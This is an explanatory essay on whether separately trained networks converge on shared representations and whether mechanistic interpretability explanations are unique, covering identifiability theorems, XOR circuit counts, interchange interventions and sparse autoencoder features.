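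In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that vision and language models agree closely even about which items are neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture of a car may have only a few other cars for neighbours, so both models pick them. In a collection of millions, the vision model can pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When the team enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection can't fully explain the drop.

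Agreement between vision and language did hold steady when the team counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours. The original score used the nearest ten out of 1,024, which is also about 1 per cent, so it measured broad categories. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail isn't the main obstacle. When the team extended the comparison to 55 language models, the newer ones did not keep getting closer to vision models as their reasoning test scores rose.

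These results are still compatible with a good deal of convergence. Working from captions, six language models from different families ranked the similarities between pictures in the same category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Between text and images, however, only the coarse structure seems to be shared.

### What identical predictions guarantee

Under certain conditions, two models must have representations that are the same up to a linear map. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves this for a large family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. This is a weaker form of identifiability, the property that the evidence and assumptions allow only one answer.

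Take a model that predicts the next word *y* from a text *x*. Its last layer turns the text into a vector *f*(*x*) of *M* numbers, and it also has a vector *g*(*y*) for each possible word. The probability of each word is

*p*(*y*|*x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is the sum of exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) over all the words, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that another model, with vectors *f*′ and *g*′ of the same length, gives exactly the same probabilities for every text and every word. To compare the two, we pick a reference word *y*₀ and subtract its log-probability from that of *y*. The term *Z*(*x*) cancels, which leaves

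log *p*(*y*|*x*) − log *p*(*y*₀|*x*) = *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)).

The left-hand side is the same for both models, so

*f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)) = *f*′(*x*) · (*g*′(*y*) − *g*′(*y*₀)).

Each choice of *y* gives one such equation. We choose *M* words for which the differences *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If these differences are the columns of a matrix *L*, and the other model's differences are the columns of *L*′, the *M* equations become

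*L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*),

where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. Because the columns of *L* are independent, *L*ᵀ has an inverse, and so

*f*(*x*) = *A f*′(*x*), with *A* = (*L*ᵀ)⁻¹*L*′ᵀ.

The matrix *A* doesn't depend on the text, so the same linear map connects the two models for every text. It is invertible if the vectors *f*(*x*) spread over all *M* dimensions, since a matrix with no inverse would flatten them into fewer. The proof needs at least *M* + 1 possible outputs. Language models easily meet this condition. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 possible outputs (words and word pieces), and the last layer of its smallest version has 768 numbers.

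### What a linear map can change

Suppose Model 1 has two numbers in its last layer, one for how large an animal is and one for how dangerous it is. Its three possible outputs have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For an animal at (3, 1), the dot products with these vectors give scores of 0, 3 and 1, which become probabilities of about 4, 84 and 11 per cent. Model 2 puts the same animal at (2, 1), and its output vectors are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the scores are again 0, 3 and 1. If Model 2's first number is always size minus danger and its second is always danger, the two models make identical predictions for every animal.

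A weighted sum can recover size from either model; in Model 2, it is the sum of the two numbers. But someone who inspected the axes one at a time would find size only in Model 1, because the first number in Model 2 is size minus danger. The weights for reading size and danger are at right angles in Model 1, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only 45 degrees apart in Model 2, at (1, 1) and (0, 1). The theorem therefore guarantees a shared representation only if we count representations that differ by an invertible linear transformation as the same.

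The theorem also covers only the last layer. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the last layers were much more alike, up to a linear map, than the three earlier layers they tested. Models with the same last layer could still compute it in different ways, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the skull networks, which produced the same picture but differed throughout their hidden layers.

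### When predictions are only nearly identical

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee nearly equivalent representations. The usual measure of the difference between two sets of predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical. The team constructed pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence for which no linear map turns one model's representation into the other's.

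Two models can give nearly identical probabilities and still have very different representations, because of how they treat unlikely outputs. Suppose two models see a picture of a cat and both give "cat" a probability of 0.999. One gives "dog" 0.0009 and "truck" 0.0001, while the other does the reverse. The KL divergence is less than 0.002, because the models disagree only on very small probabilities. But the theorem's proof uses logarithms of ratios, and the log-ratio of dog to truck is about 2.2 in one model and −2.2 in the other. One model can therefore place cats close to dogs while the other places them close to trucks, with almost no loss of accuracy. In one series of constructed pairs, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the average CCA score stayed at or below 0.001.

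Trained networks can differ in a similar way. The team trained an image classifier twice, with only two numbers in its last layer. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in the other. The runs performed almost equally well, but their CCA score was only 0.55. Their probabilities weren't nearly equal, so this pair is not a direct example of the theorem. In a separate experiment with artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which somewhat supports Huh and colleagues' view of model size.

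In a later experiment, reported in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher network to recognise kinds of birds and attributes such as crest colour, then trained student networks to imitate its predictions. Students trained in the standard way, by reducing the KL divergence, identified 93 per cent of the birds, compared with the teacher's 91 per cent. A simple probe read the attributes from the teacher with 92 per cent accuracy, but from these students with only 6 per cent, where guessing would give 3. Other students learned to match the teacher's scores for all the outputs before conversion to probabilities, so the unlikely outputs counted too. Probes read the attributes from these students with 72 to 75 per cent accuracy. Attributes that a simple probe can read from one model may therefore not be readable in the same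 way from another that behaves almost identically.

### Agreement hidden by superposition

Networks can also be more alike than a neuron-by-neuron comparison shows. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) studied networks that hold the same features but spread them over their neurons differently. Suppose a neuron in one network responds equally to features 1 and 2, and its best match in another network responds equally to features 2 and 3. If the features vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between the two neurons is only 0.5, even if both networks represent all three features perfectly.

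The team tested this on small networks that had to represent 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They trained pairs from different random starts, and the networks in each pair arranged their shared features differently. The team then used sparse autoencoders to separate the features, and matched the features instead of the neurons. Similarity rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, and came close to the maximum for those with 32. It fell for those with 8, possibly because the networks in each pair had kept too few of the same features. The team found similar gains in the deeper layers of image networks trained on photographs. In the small networks they could check the recovered features against the true ones, which nobody can do for a large model.

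This is good evidence that matching neurons can underestimate how much two networks share. We can't use it to estimate how much of the gap between vision and language models is hidden agreement, because Koepke and colleagues compared how the models arrange inputs rather than matching their neurons.

### Concepts that translate between minds

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind will settle on roughly the concepts people use, because in much of the world only a few quantities help predict what will happen. In a container of gas, for example, the molecules collide so often that information about where each one started soon becomes useless. Only a few quantities, such as the gas's energy and volume, still help predict what it will do. Any mind that needs to predict the gas has a reason to track those quantities, whatever the mind is made of.

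In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and David Lorell give three conditions under which a concept in one mind must have an equivalent in another:

1. Predictive agreement: both minds expect the same new observations.
2. Mediation: once you know the concept's value, the parts of an observation tell you nothing more about each other.
3. Redundancy: you can still work out the concept's value if any one part is missing.

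Four measurements from each of about 150 iris flowers illustrate this. A standard program sorts the flowers into clusters of similar ones. The cluster label satisfies mediation if, within a cluster, knowing a flower's petal length doesn't help you predict its petal width. It satisfies redundancy if any three of the measurements are enough to identify the cluster. Lorell ran the program twice from different starting points. Each run's labels contained about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing a flower's label in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other. Mediation held exactly, but only because the program assumes that measurements are independent within a cluster, which may not be true of real flowers.

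*Natural Latents* (2025) shows that mediation and redundancy are both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee of this kind. It also suggests why minds might come to use such concepts. A system with limited capacity benefits from a compact summary, and one that can't rely on any single input benefits from a concept it can recover from several. The guarantee does not cover every human concept. Whether a plant is a weed, for example, depends on what the gardener wants, so measuring the plant cannot settle it.

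Predictive agreement is the hardest condition to relax. Wentworth and Lorell don't yet know how to handle two minds that only approximately agree about new observations. The examples with tiny KL divergences suggest that how one measures the disagreement matters a lot.

### What convergence would show

Even strong similarity between today's models might come from the data people trained them on. Photographs and captions both record what people found worth recording, and Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data would be enough to produce the agreement about broad categories. Huh and colleagues add that designers often aim for human-like systems, and that the available hardware suits some designs better than others. A better test would compare models with different architectures and separate sources of data, including some from instruments that record things people can't perceive.

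Researchers also disagree about what the models would be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that separately trained models share semantic structure but rejects the Platonic account of it. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, which isn't a representation, so a representation couldn't turn into it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that correlations between models can't show what their states are about, a limitation that also applied to Lässig's matching of output neurons.

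Even if all good models shared their representations, sharing would be normal, but it wouldn't be necessary for understanding. Octopuses and people separately evolved eyes with a single lens, which suggests that this is a good way to build an eye. But bees see with thousands of tiny lenses, so sight doesn't require a single lens.

The argument from many tasks comes closest to showing that understanding requires a unique representation. But even if each new task rules out some representations, more than one could remain after all of them. The linear theorem shows that two models can agree on every prediction and still have different representations. On an ability-based account of understanding, a system that used a different representation and could do everything the others do would understand just as much.

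An AGI that learned mostly from human text and images would probably share many of our everyday concepts, at least roughly, because it is hard to predict what people will write about dogs, debts or promises without keeping track of those things. We should be less confident about fine distinctions, since models that agree about typical cases may classify unusual ones differently. We should also be less confident that an AGI that learned mainly from its own experiments or unfamiliar sensors would share our concepts, and it could have some that people lack.

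Wentworth's conditions suggest which human concepts an AGI is most likely to share. An AGI that predicts the world much better than we do will disagree with us about some of what will happen, so the condition of predictive agreement will not hold in those cases. *Natural Latents* discusses a similar problem for scientists who replace a theory with a better one, and finds that their old concepts can carry over for the parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly. People are good at predicting what chairs and teacups will do but bad at predicting recessions, so an AGI is more likely to share our concept of a teacup than our concept of a recession.

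## Does a network's behaviour have one correct mechanistic explanation?

Two researchers who study the same network can also disagree about how it works. A mechanistic explanation consists of the algorithm that the network carries out and the places in the network where each step happens. Researchers often write as if a behaviour had only one such explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) list papers that refer to "discovering the circuit" for a task, and then test whether there is only one.

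### Circuits first or algorithms first

One approach is to search for a circuit that produces the behaviour, and then work out what each neuron in it does. To test a circuit, researchers run it with the rest of the network removed. The circuit error is the fraction of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the whole network's. An interpretation then gives each neuron's activations a meaning, such as "above 0.5 means that at least one input is 1". The interpretation is consistent if these meanings match the algorithm's steps on every input.

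The other approach is to propose an algorithm and then search the network for its intermediate steps. The usual test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. They then rerun the base, replacing the activations thought to hold one of the algorithm's variables with those from the source run. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output should match what the algorithm gives for the base input when that variable is set to its value from the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of base–source pairs for which the two outputs match.

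### Reading a network that computes XOR

XOR, or "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a network computes it with two neurons, *p* = *A* + *B* and *q* = 2 − *A* − *B*. Later layers output the smaller of *p* and *q*, which ReLU neurons can compute as *p* − ReLU(*p* − *q*), and any output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs | *p* | *q* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
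| Exactly one is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

We could take *p* ≥ 1 to mean that at least one input is 1, and *q* ≥ 1 to mean that the inputs are not both 1, so that the network outputs 1 when both conditions hold. Or we could take *p* = 2 to mean that both inputs are 1, and *q* = 2 to mean that neither is, so that the network outputs 1 when neither condition holds. Both interpretations are consistent on all four input combinations, but *p* stands for "at least one" in the first and "both" in the second.

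An interchange intervention can settle this. With (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing *p* raises it from 1 to 2 while *q* stays at 1. The smaller number is still 1, so the output is still 1. This is the expected result if *p* stands for "at least one", which is true of both inputs. If *p* stood for "both", the output would have changed to 0. "At least one" predicts the output correctly for all 16 pairs of base and source, and "both" for only six, which gives IIAs of 1 and 0.375.

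The formula behind the failed interpretation, "not (both or neither)", passes with an IIA of 1 if we attach it to the neurons differently, so that *p* = 0 means that neither input is 1 and *q* = 0 means that both are. Two formulas now pass, this one and "at least one and not both", but they are equivalent by one of De Morgan's laws of logic. They divide the activations of *p* and *q* at the same points and differ only in which side of each division has a name, so no experiment on the network could give evidence for one over the other.

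### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively and found 85 circuits with zero error. For each circuit, they listed every consistent way to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from algorithms and looked for ways to map them onto the network. They tested only two formulas and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each formula.

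Larger networks had more explanations. As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the team tested only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

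Learning several tasks had the opposite effect. When the team trained networks with three neurons per layer on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations for each gate fell as the number of gates increased to four, then levelled off. A network that performs more tasks probably has less spare capacity for alternative circuits. Language models are far larger than these networks and also perform far more tasks, so the two effects would work against each other, and experiments this small can't show which is stronger.

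Changes in training didn't remove the problem. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers were small enough to search, and they contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, it can be joined to any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

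These totals include explanations that differ only in form. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places, and they treat differently written formulas as different algorithms. They list the results in detail for one XOR network, where four of the 56 formulas they tried passed the interchange test, with 12 mappings among them. Two of the four are the same pair as in the example above, attached to the same neurons. The other two are equivalent to each other and only add a second check that at least one input is 1. The algorithm in this network is therefore close to unique, but its location is less certain because either of two neurons could hold the variable for "at least one".

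The same network had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and some of these interpretations do conflict. One circuit has 24 interpretations. In half of them a certain neuron computes "not both", and in the other half it computes "neither". The two groups use different thresholds to separate the neuron's high activations from its low ones, as the two readings of *p* did. A consistency test can't show which is right because it uses only the activations that ordinary inputs produce. An interchange intervention might, because it creates new combinations of activations. The weakness of the consistency test probably explains much of the difference between 12 and 114,230.

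### Matching any network to any algorithm

The interchange test can also be too easy to pass. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first apply a map, such as a rotation, to a layer's activations. They then swap part of the result and reverse the map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, with perfect IIA. The proof rests on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some set of activations that leads to it.

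The map in this proof works much like Block's conversation machine, which looked up every reply. Each input produces different activations, so the map can use them to look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input. After the swap, the map can supply activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer, since for every answer there are activations that produce it. The map itself implements the algorithm, so a perfect score shows almost nothing about the network.

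Sutter and colleagues showed that maps like this can be learned in practice. They used sentences that mention two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then say that Kristi gave something to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names are repeated. They tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models. With a flexible nonlinear map, the IIA reached 100 per cent even for untrained models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

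When the team allowed only rotations, the IIA rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as it should if the test measures something the model has learned. Rotations also gave more information about where the algorithm's variables were located. In a small network that compared two pairs of objects, the team found the variables much more easily in the early layers than in the third when using rotations, but almost equally well in every layer when using the nonlinear map.

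Testing the map on new inputs can expose some false matches. Nonlinear maps trained on one set of names did badly on sentences with different names. But they did well on new sentences with the original names, so an ordinary test on held-out data would not have revealed the problem.

The interchange test therefore needs an assumption about how networks encode information, usually that they encode it linearly, as directions in activation space. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this as a reasonable heuristic because later parts of a network can easily read linearly encoded information. It adds that nobody then knew of a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite evidence that some networks do encode some concepts nonlinearly. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss these concepts,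 but allowing any map risks finding algorithms the network doesn't implement.

In a follow-up, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that even linear maps can produce false matches. Suppose one neuron in a language model records a subject's gender, with −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, but no later part of the model uses it. A separate direction records whether the subject is singular (−1) or plural (1), and makes the model write "is" or "are". "The man" is then (−3, −1) and "the woman" is (3, −1). A rotation of 45 degrees gives a new axis that combines the two numbers. If we replace the man's position on this axis with the woman's, both of the man's numbers rise by 3, to (0, 2). The second number is now positive, so the model writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses it that way. The team found such false features, which they call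 parasite features, in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A correct explanation should therefore have a high IIA, but an incorrect one can have a high IIA too.

### Several groups of neurons with the same effect

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but Yavuz (2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*) exhaustively tested small groups of neurons in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. To answer one question with "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*, the models first had to identify the main character, Simba. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from a question asking who the main character is. The models then ranked "Simba" above "Scar".

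Yavuz repeated this with all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and did the same for other two-step questions. In one model, four neurons were enough to change the *Lion King* answer. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less confident of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results.

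These subsets don't have to be rival explanations, because the neurons' effects mostly added up. The 12 neurons are like people pushing a stalled car. If any three of them can move it, two different teams of three will each succeed, and more teams could move a lighter car. Two teams succeeding doesn't mean that the car has two separate mechanisms for moving.

### Seventy-five circuits for the same tasks

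Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared whole circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models read five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and had to produce the target. The team chose words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control condition. For each model and condition, they drew three sets of words and used each set to extract a circuit, which made 75 circuits. Their extraction program removes the internal connections that barely affect a model's output.

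The circuits differed a great deal. The team measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits shared by the number that appeared in either. For circuits from different bands, the average overlap ranged from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from the same band were slightly more alike, which might suggest that the models use different mechanisms to copy rare and common words.

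To test this, the team started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one band. Specialised connections should have helped mainly with words from their own band. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the other conditions. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the connections' own band.

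The connections common to all five conditions alone recovered 71 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 per cent in the largest. Adding the connections that appeared in three or four of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap in every model except the smallest, which was poor at the task. This larger set includes the heads (parts of the attention blocks) that do the copying. Some heads record which word came before each word, and others use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

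The models probably have several routes for the same information. If either of two connections is enough, the program can remove one but not both, and small differences in the input can determine which one it keeps. Even repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three runs, although the circuits performed almost equally well on each other's test data.

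To check that the method could detect two mechanisms where they exist, the team trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. After the other, it had to answer from a memorised table using only the prompt's final word. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, switching off parts of the model confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In those six, the circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

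In a smaller experiment on choosing between "is" and "are", structurally different circuits also worked almost equally well across frequency bands. Connections that appeared in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

The team also replaced the models' internal states for words in one band with states from another. In the four larger models, the IIA was at least 0.94, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within them. But these scores are weaker evidence of a common mechanism than they seem, because the team reports them for the layer where swapping worked best, usually near the end of the model. By then the model may already have found the target word, so the swap could carry over the answer regardless of how the model found it.

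The results come from one family of models, two narrow tasks and one kind of variation in the input. They describe connections between large components, so they could miss specialisation inside a component or at particular positions in the text. The experiment with two rules was unusually clear-cut, and the same tests might miss subtler competition between mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits with one another but didn't count the possible interpretations of each circuit, which were the main reason the XOR networks had so many explanations.

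### When two interpretations are equivalent

Comparing circuits one pair at a time can't show whether two interpretations are equivalent, because one interpretation may fit many circuits. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose comparing all the networks that could implement each interpretation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that could implement either one could also implement the other.

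By this definition, "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)" are equivalent, because any network that implements one formula implements the other once we reverse the labels. XOR can also be computed as "only the first input is 1, or only the second is", which gives the same answers but is a different algorithm. The network with *p* and *q* does not implement this third formula, because each neuron has the same activation for (1, 0) as for (0, 1), so their activations don't show which input is 1.

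Nobody can check every implementation of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They measure how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into another's. If two models share an interpretation, each should resemble the other about as much as it resembles its own variants, and the score is close to 1. If each model always resembles its own variants more, the score is 0.

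They tested the method on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two counted to find duplicates. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. The score can therefore reflect similarity between algorithms that are not identical.

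Sun and Toneva also tried the method on GPT-2 and Pythia models, using the task of working out who received something. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between them was 0.13. However, Sun and Toneva used the published circuits to decide which parts of each model didn't matter. The method can show that two models have the same interpretation without identifying it, but someone still has to find a reasonably good circuit first.

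As with the clock and pizza networks, the answer depends on the level of detail. Sun and Toneva argue that a useful definition of equivalence has to start from a chosen level of abstraction. The answer also depends on which maps we allow, because with arbitrary nonlinear maps almost any network implements any algorithm for its task. Once we have chosen the level of abstraction and the allowed maps, whether two interpretations are equivalent has an objective answer.

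### Which disagreements are real?

Two explanations conflict if they imply different results for some intervention or new input. The two readings of *p* conflict in this way, as do the interpretations of a neuron as "not both" and "neither". The two De Morgan formulas are compatible, and so are two Pythia circuits for copying if each is offered only as a set of connections that is sufficient for the task. Claiming that some of those connections are a special mechanism for rare words would create a real disagreement, but the transfer results are evidence against that claim.

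Some explanations are true but incomplete. Suppose a network computes XOR twice, once as "at least one and not both" and once as "only the first or only the second", and adds the results. The two halves use different algorithms, but each gives the right answers alone, so each is a perfect circuit, with a circuit error of zero. An explanation can therefore have zero circuit error and still leave out half of what the network does.

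An interchange intervention can show that the first algorithm doesn't describe the whole network. If we run the network on (1, 0) and replace *p* with its value for (0, 0), the first half's output changes to 0. The other half still outputs 1, so the network does too, whereas the first algorithm predicts 0. At this level of detail, the whole network has one correct explanation, which includes both halves.

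### Narrowing the candidates

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose among explanations, because it would be strange to reject a completely different explanation just for using one more neuron. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

They suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's internal states, except those shown to have no causal effect. Researchers can partly check this by removing the circuit and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. In the network that computes XOR twice, removing either half leaves the behaviour intact, which shows that the other half matters too. The 75 copying circuits in Pythia all passed this test. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy to less than 1 per cent.

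Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times, keeping the connections that appear in most runs, and testing it under other conditions. They also recommend testing only the connections that the circuit lists, whereas many researchers keep all other connections leading out of the circuit's components as well. This more lenient test raised the accuracy of the small core common to all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

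The choice of intervention can also change which explanation seems right. In another experiment, Yavuz asked a language model about capital cities and set 12 selected neurons to zero. The model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one fell by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so they seem to have supplied something the model always needed. The zeroing result alone could have been mistaken for evidence that they held information about particular cities.

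Méloux and colleagues also point to proposals that an explanation should pass several tests. They didn't count their XOR explanations again under a combination of stricter criteria, so we don't know how many would pass. They doubt that the number will always fall to one, and draw a comparison with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms. The Lagrangian version describes a swinging pendulum by its angle and how fast the angle is changing, and the Hamiltonian version by its angle and momentum. Both predict the same motion. But for a pendulum, each description can be translated into the other without losing anything, so the two descriptions are more like the two De Morgan formulas than the conflicting readings of *p*.

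## Is there one right set of units for describing a network?

Researchers who disagree about how an XOR network works still agree about its parts, because all their explanations refer to the same few neurons. With language models, they also disagree about what the parts are. Some describe a model in terms of its own neurons, and others use directions that a second network learns from the model's activations. If no single set of units is the right one, some apparent disagreements about how a model works may only come from describing it in different units.

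### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Early studies of image networks found many neurons with an obvious meaning and some that seemed to have several. Cammarata recalls the most famous of these, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers graded the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the grader couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

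The leading explanation was superposition. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so each neuron helps represent two unrelated concepts. With three neurons, this scheme represents no extra concepts because there are only three pairs, but 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs.

Concepts that share neurons can interfere with each other. If a cat sits on a chair, the activations add up to 2, 1 and 1. A later neuron that detects bread by adding neurons 2 and 3 then gets a total of 2, the same as for real bread. A network can therefore represent extra concepts this way only if few of them occur together. If networks do this, labelling each neuron is a mistake, because the concepts correspond to combinations of neurons.

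### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those combinations. Its first half, the encoder, turns a vector of activations *x* into a much longer list of feature activations *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, most of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, has one direction *d*ᵢ for each feature and rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*,

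where *b* is a constant vector. Training minimises

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λS*(*f*).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. It makes the autoencoder keep the information in the activations. But many sets of directions can rebuild the activations perfectly, including the neuron axes and any rotation of them, so this term alone does not favor one set over another.

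The second term is the sparsity penalty, which favours sets that need only a few active features for each input. *S*(*f*) is often the sum of the feature activations, and *λ* is its weight. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest feature activations for each input.

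These features were often much easier to understand than neurons, and many researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would list everything a model represents. They could then use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) says the units in such a list would have to be unique, complete (with nothing missing) and atomic (with no smaller parts).

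### The same data, different features

The simplest test of uniqueness is to train the same autoencoder twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's random starting weights. Two runs could learn the same features in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs features across the runs to maximize their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

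By this standard, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on a small Pythia model, shared 42 per cent of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent. Adding more runs slowly reduced the share of features unique to one run. Among nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

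The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder might never have learned that the model had anything like the first feature.

The amount of agreement depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders with a sum penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small sum-penalty autoencoders on GPT-2 found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. Longer training also raised agreement. Adding features lowered it, though one would expect it to rise if larger autoencoders were approaching a single true list.

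Low agreement doesn't prove that the runs captured different information. Suppose one run has a single feature for large blue squares, and another has separate features for large, blue and square things. If those three are at right angles, the combined direction has a similarity of only 0.58 to each of them, and the matching would count all four as unshared. But the two lists would be different, and a researcher would have no reason to call either one *the* features of the model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, but only one of many.

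### Features that are missing and features that divide

Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity by comparing autoencoders of different sizes. They trained eight on the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and used two existing ones for Google's Gemma 2.

The first method, stitching, adds a feature from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature supplied information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller autoencoder already had that information, which is now included twice. Features with no close match in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder was incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". Where this feature was active, the smaller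 autoencoder's reconstruction error was about 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.
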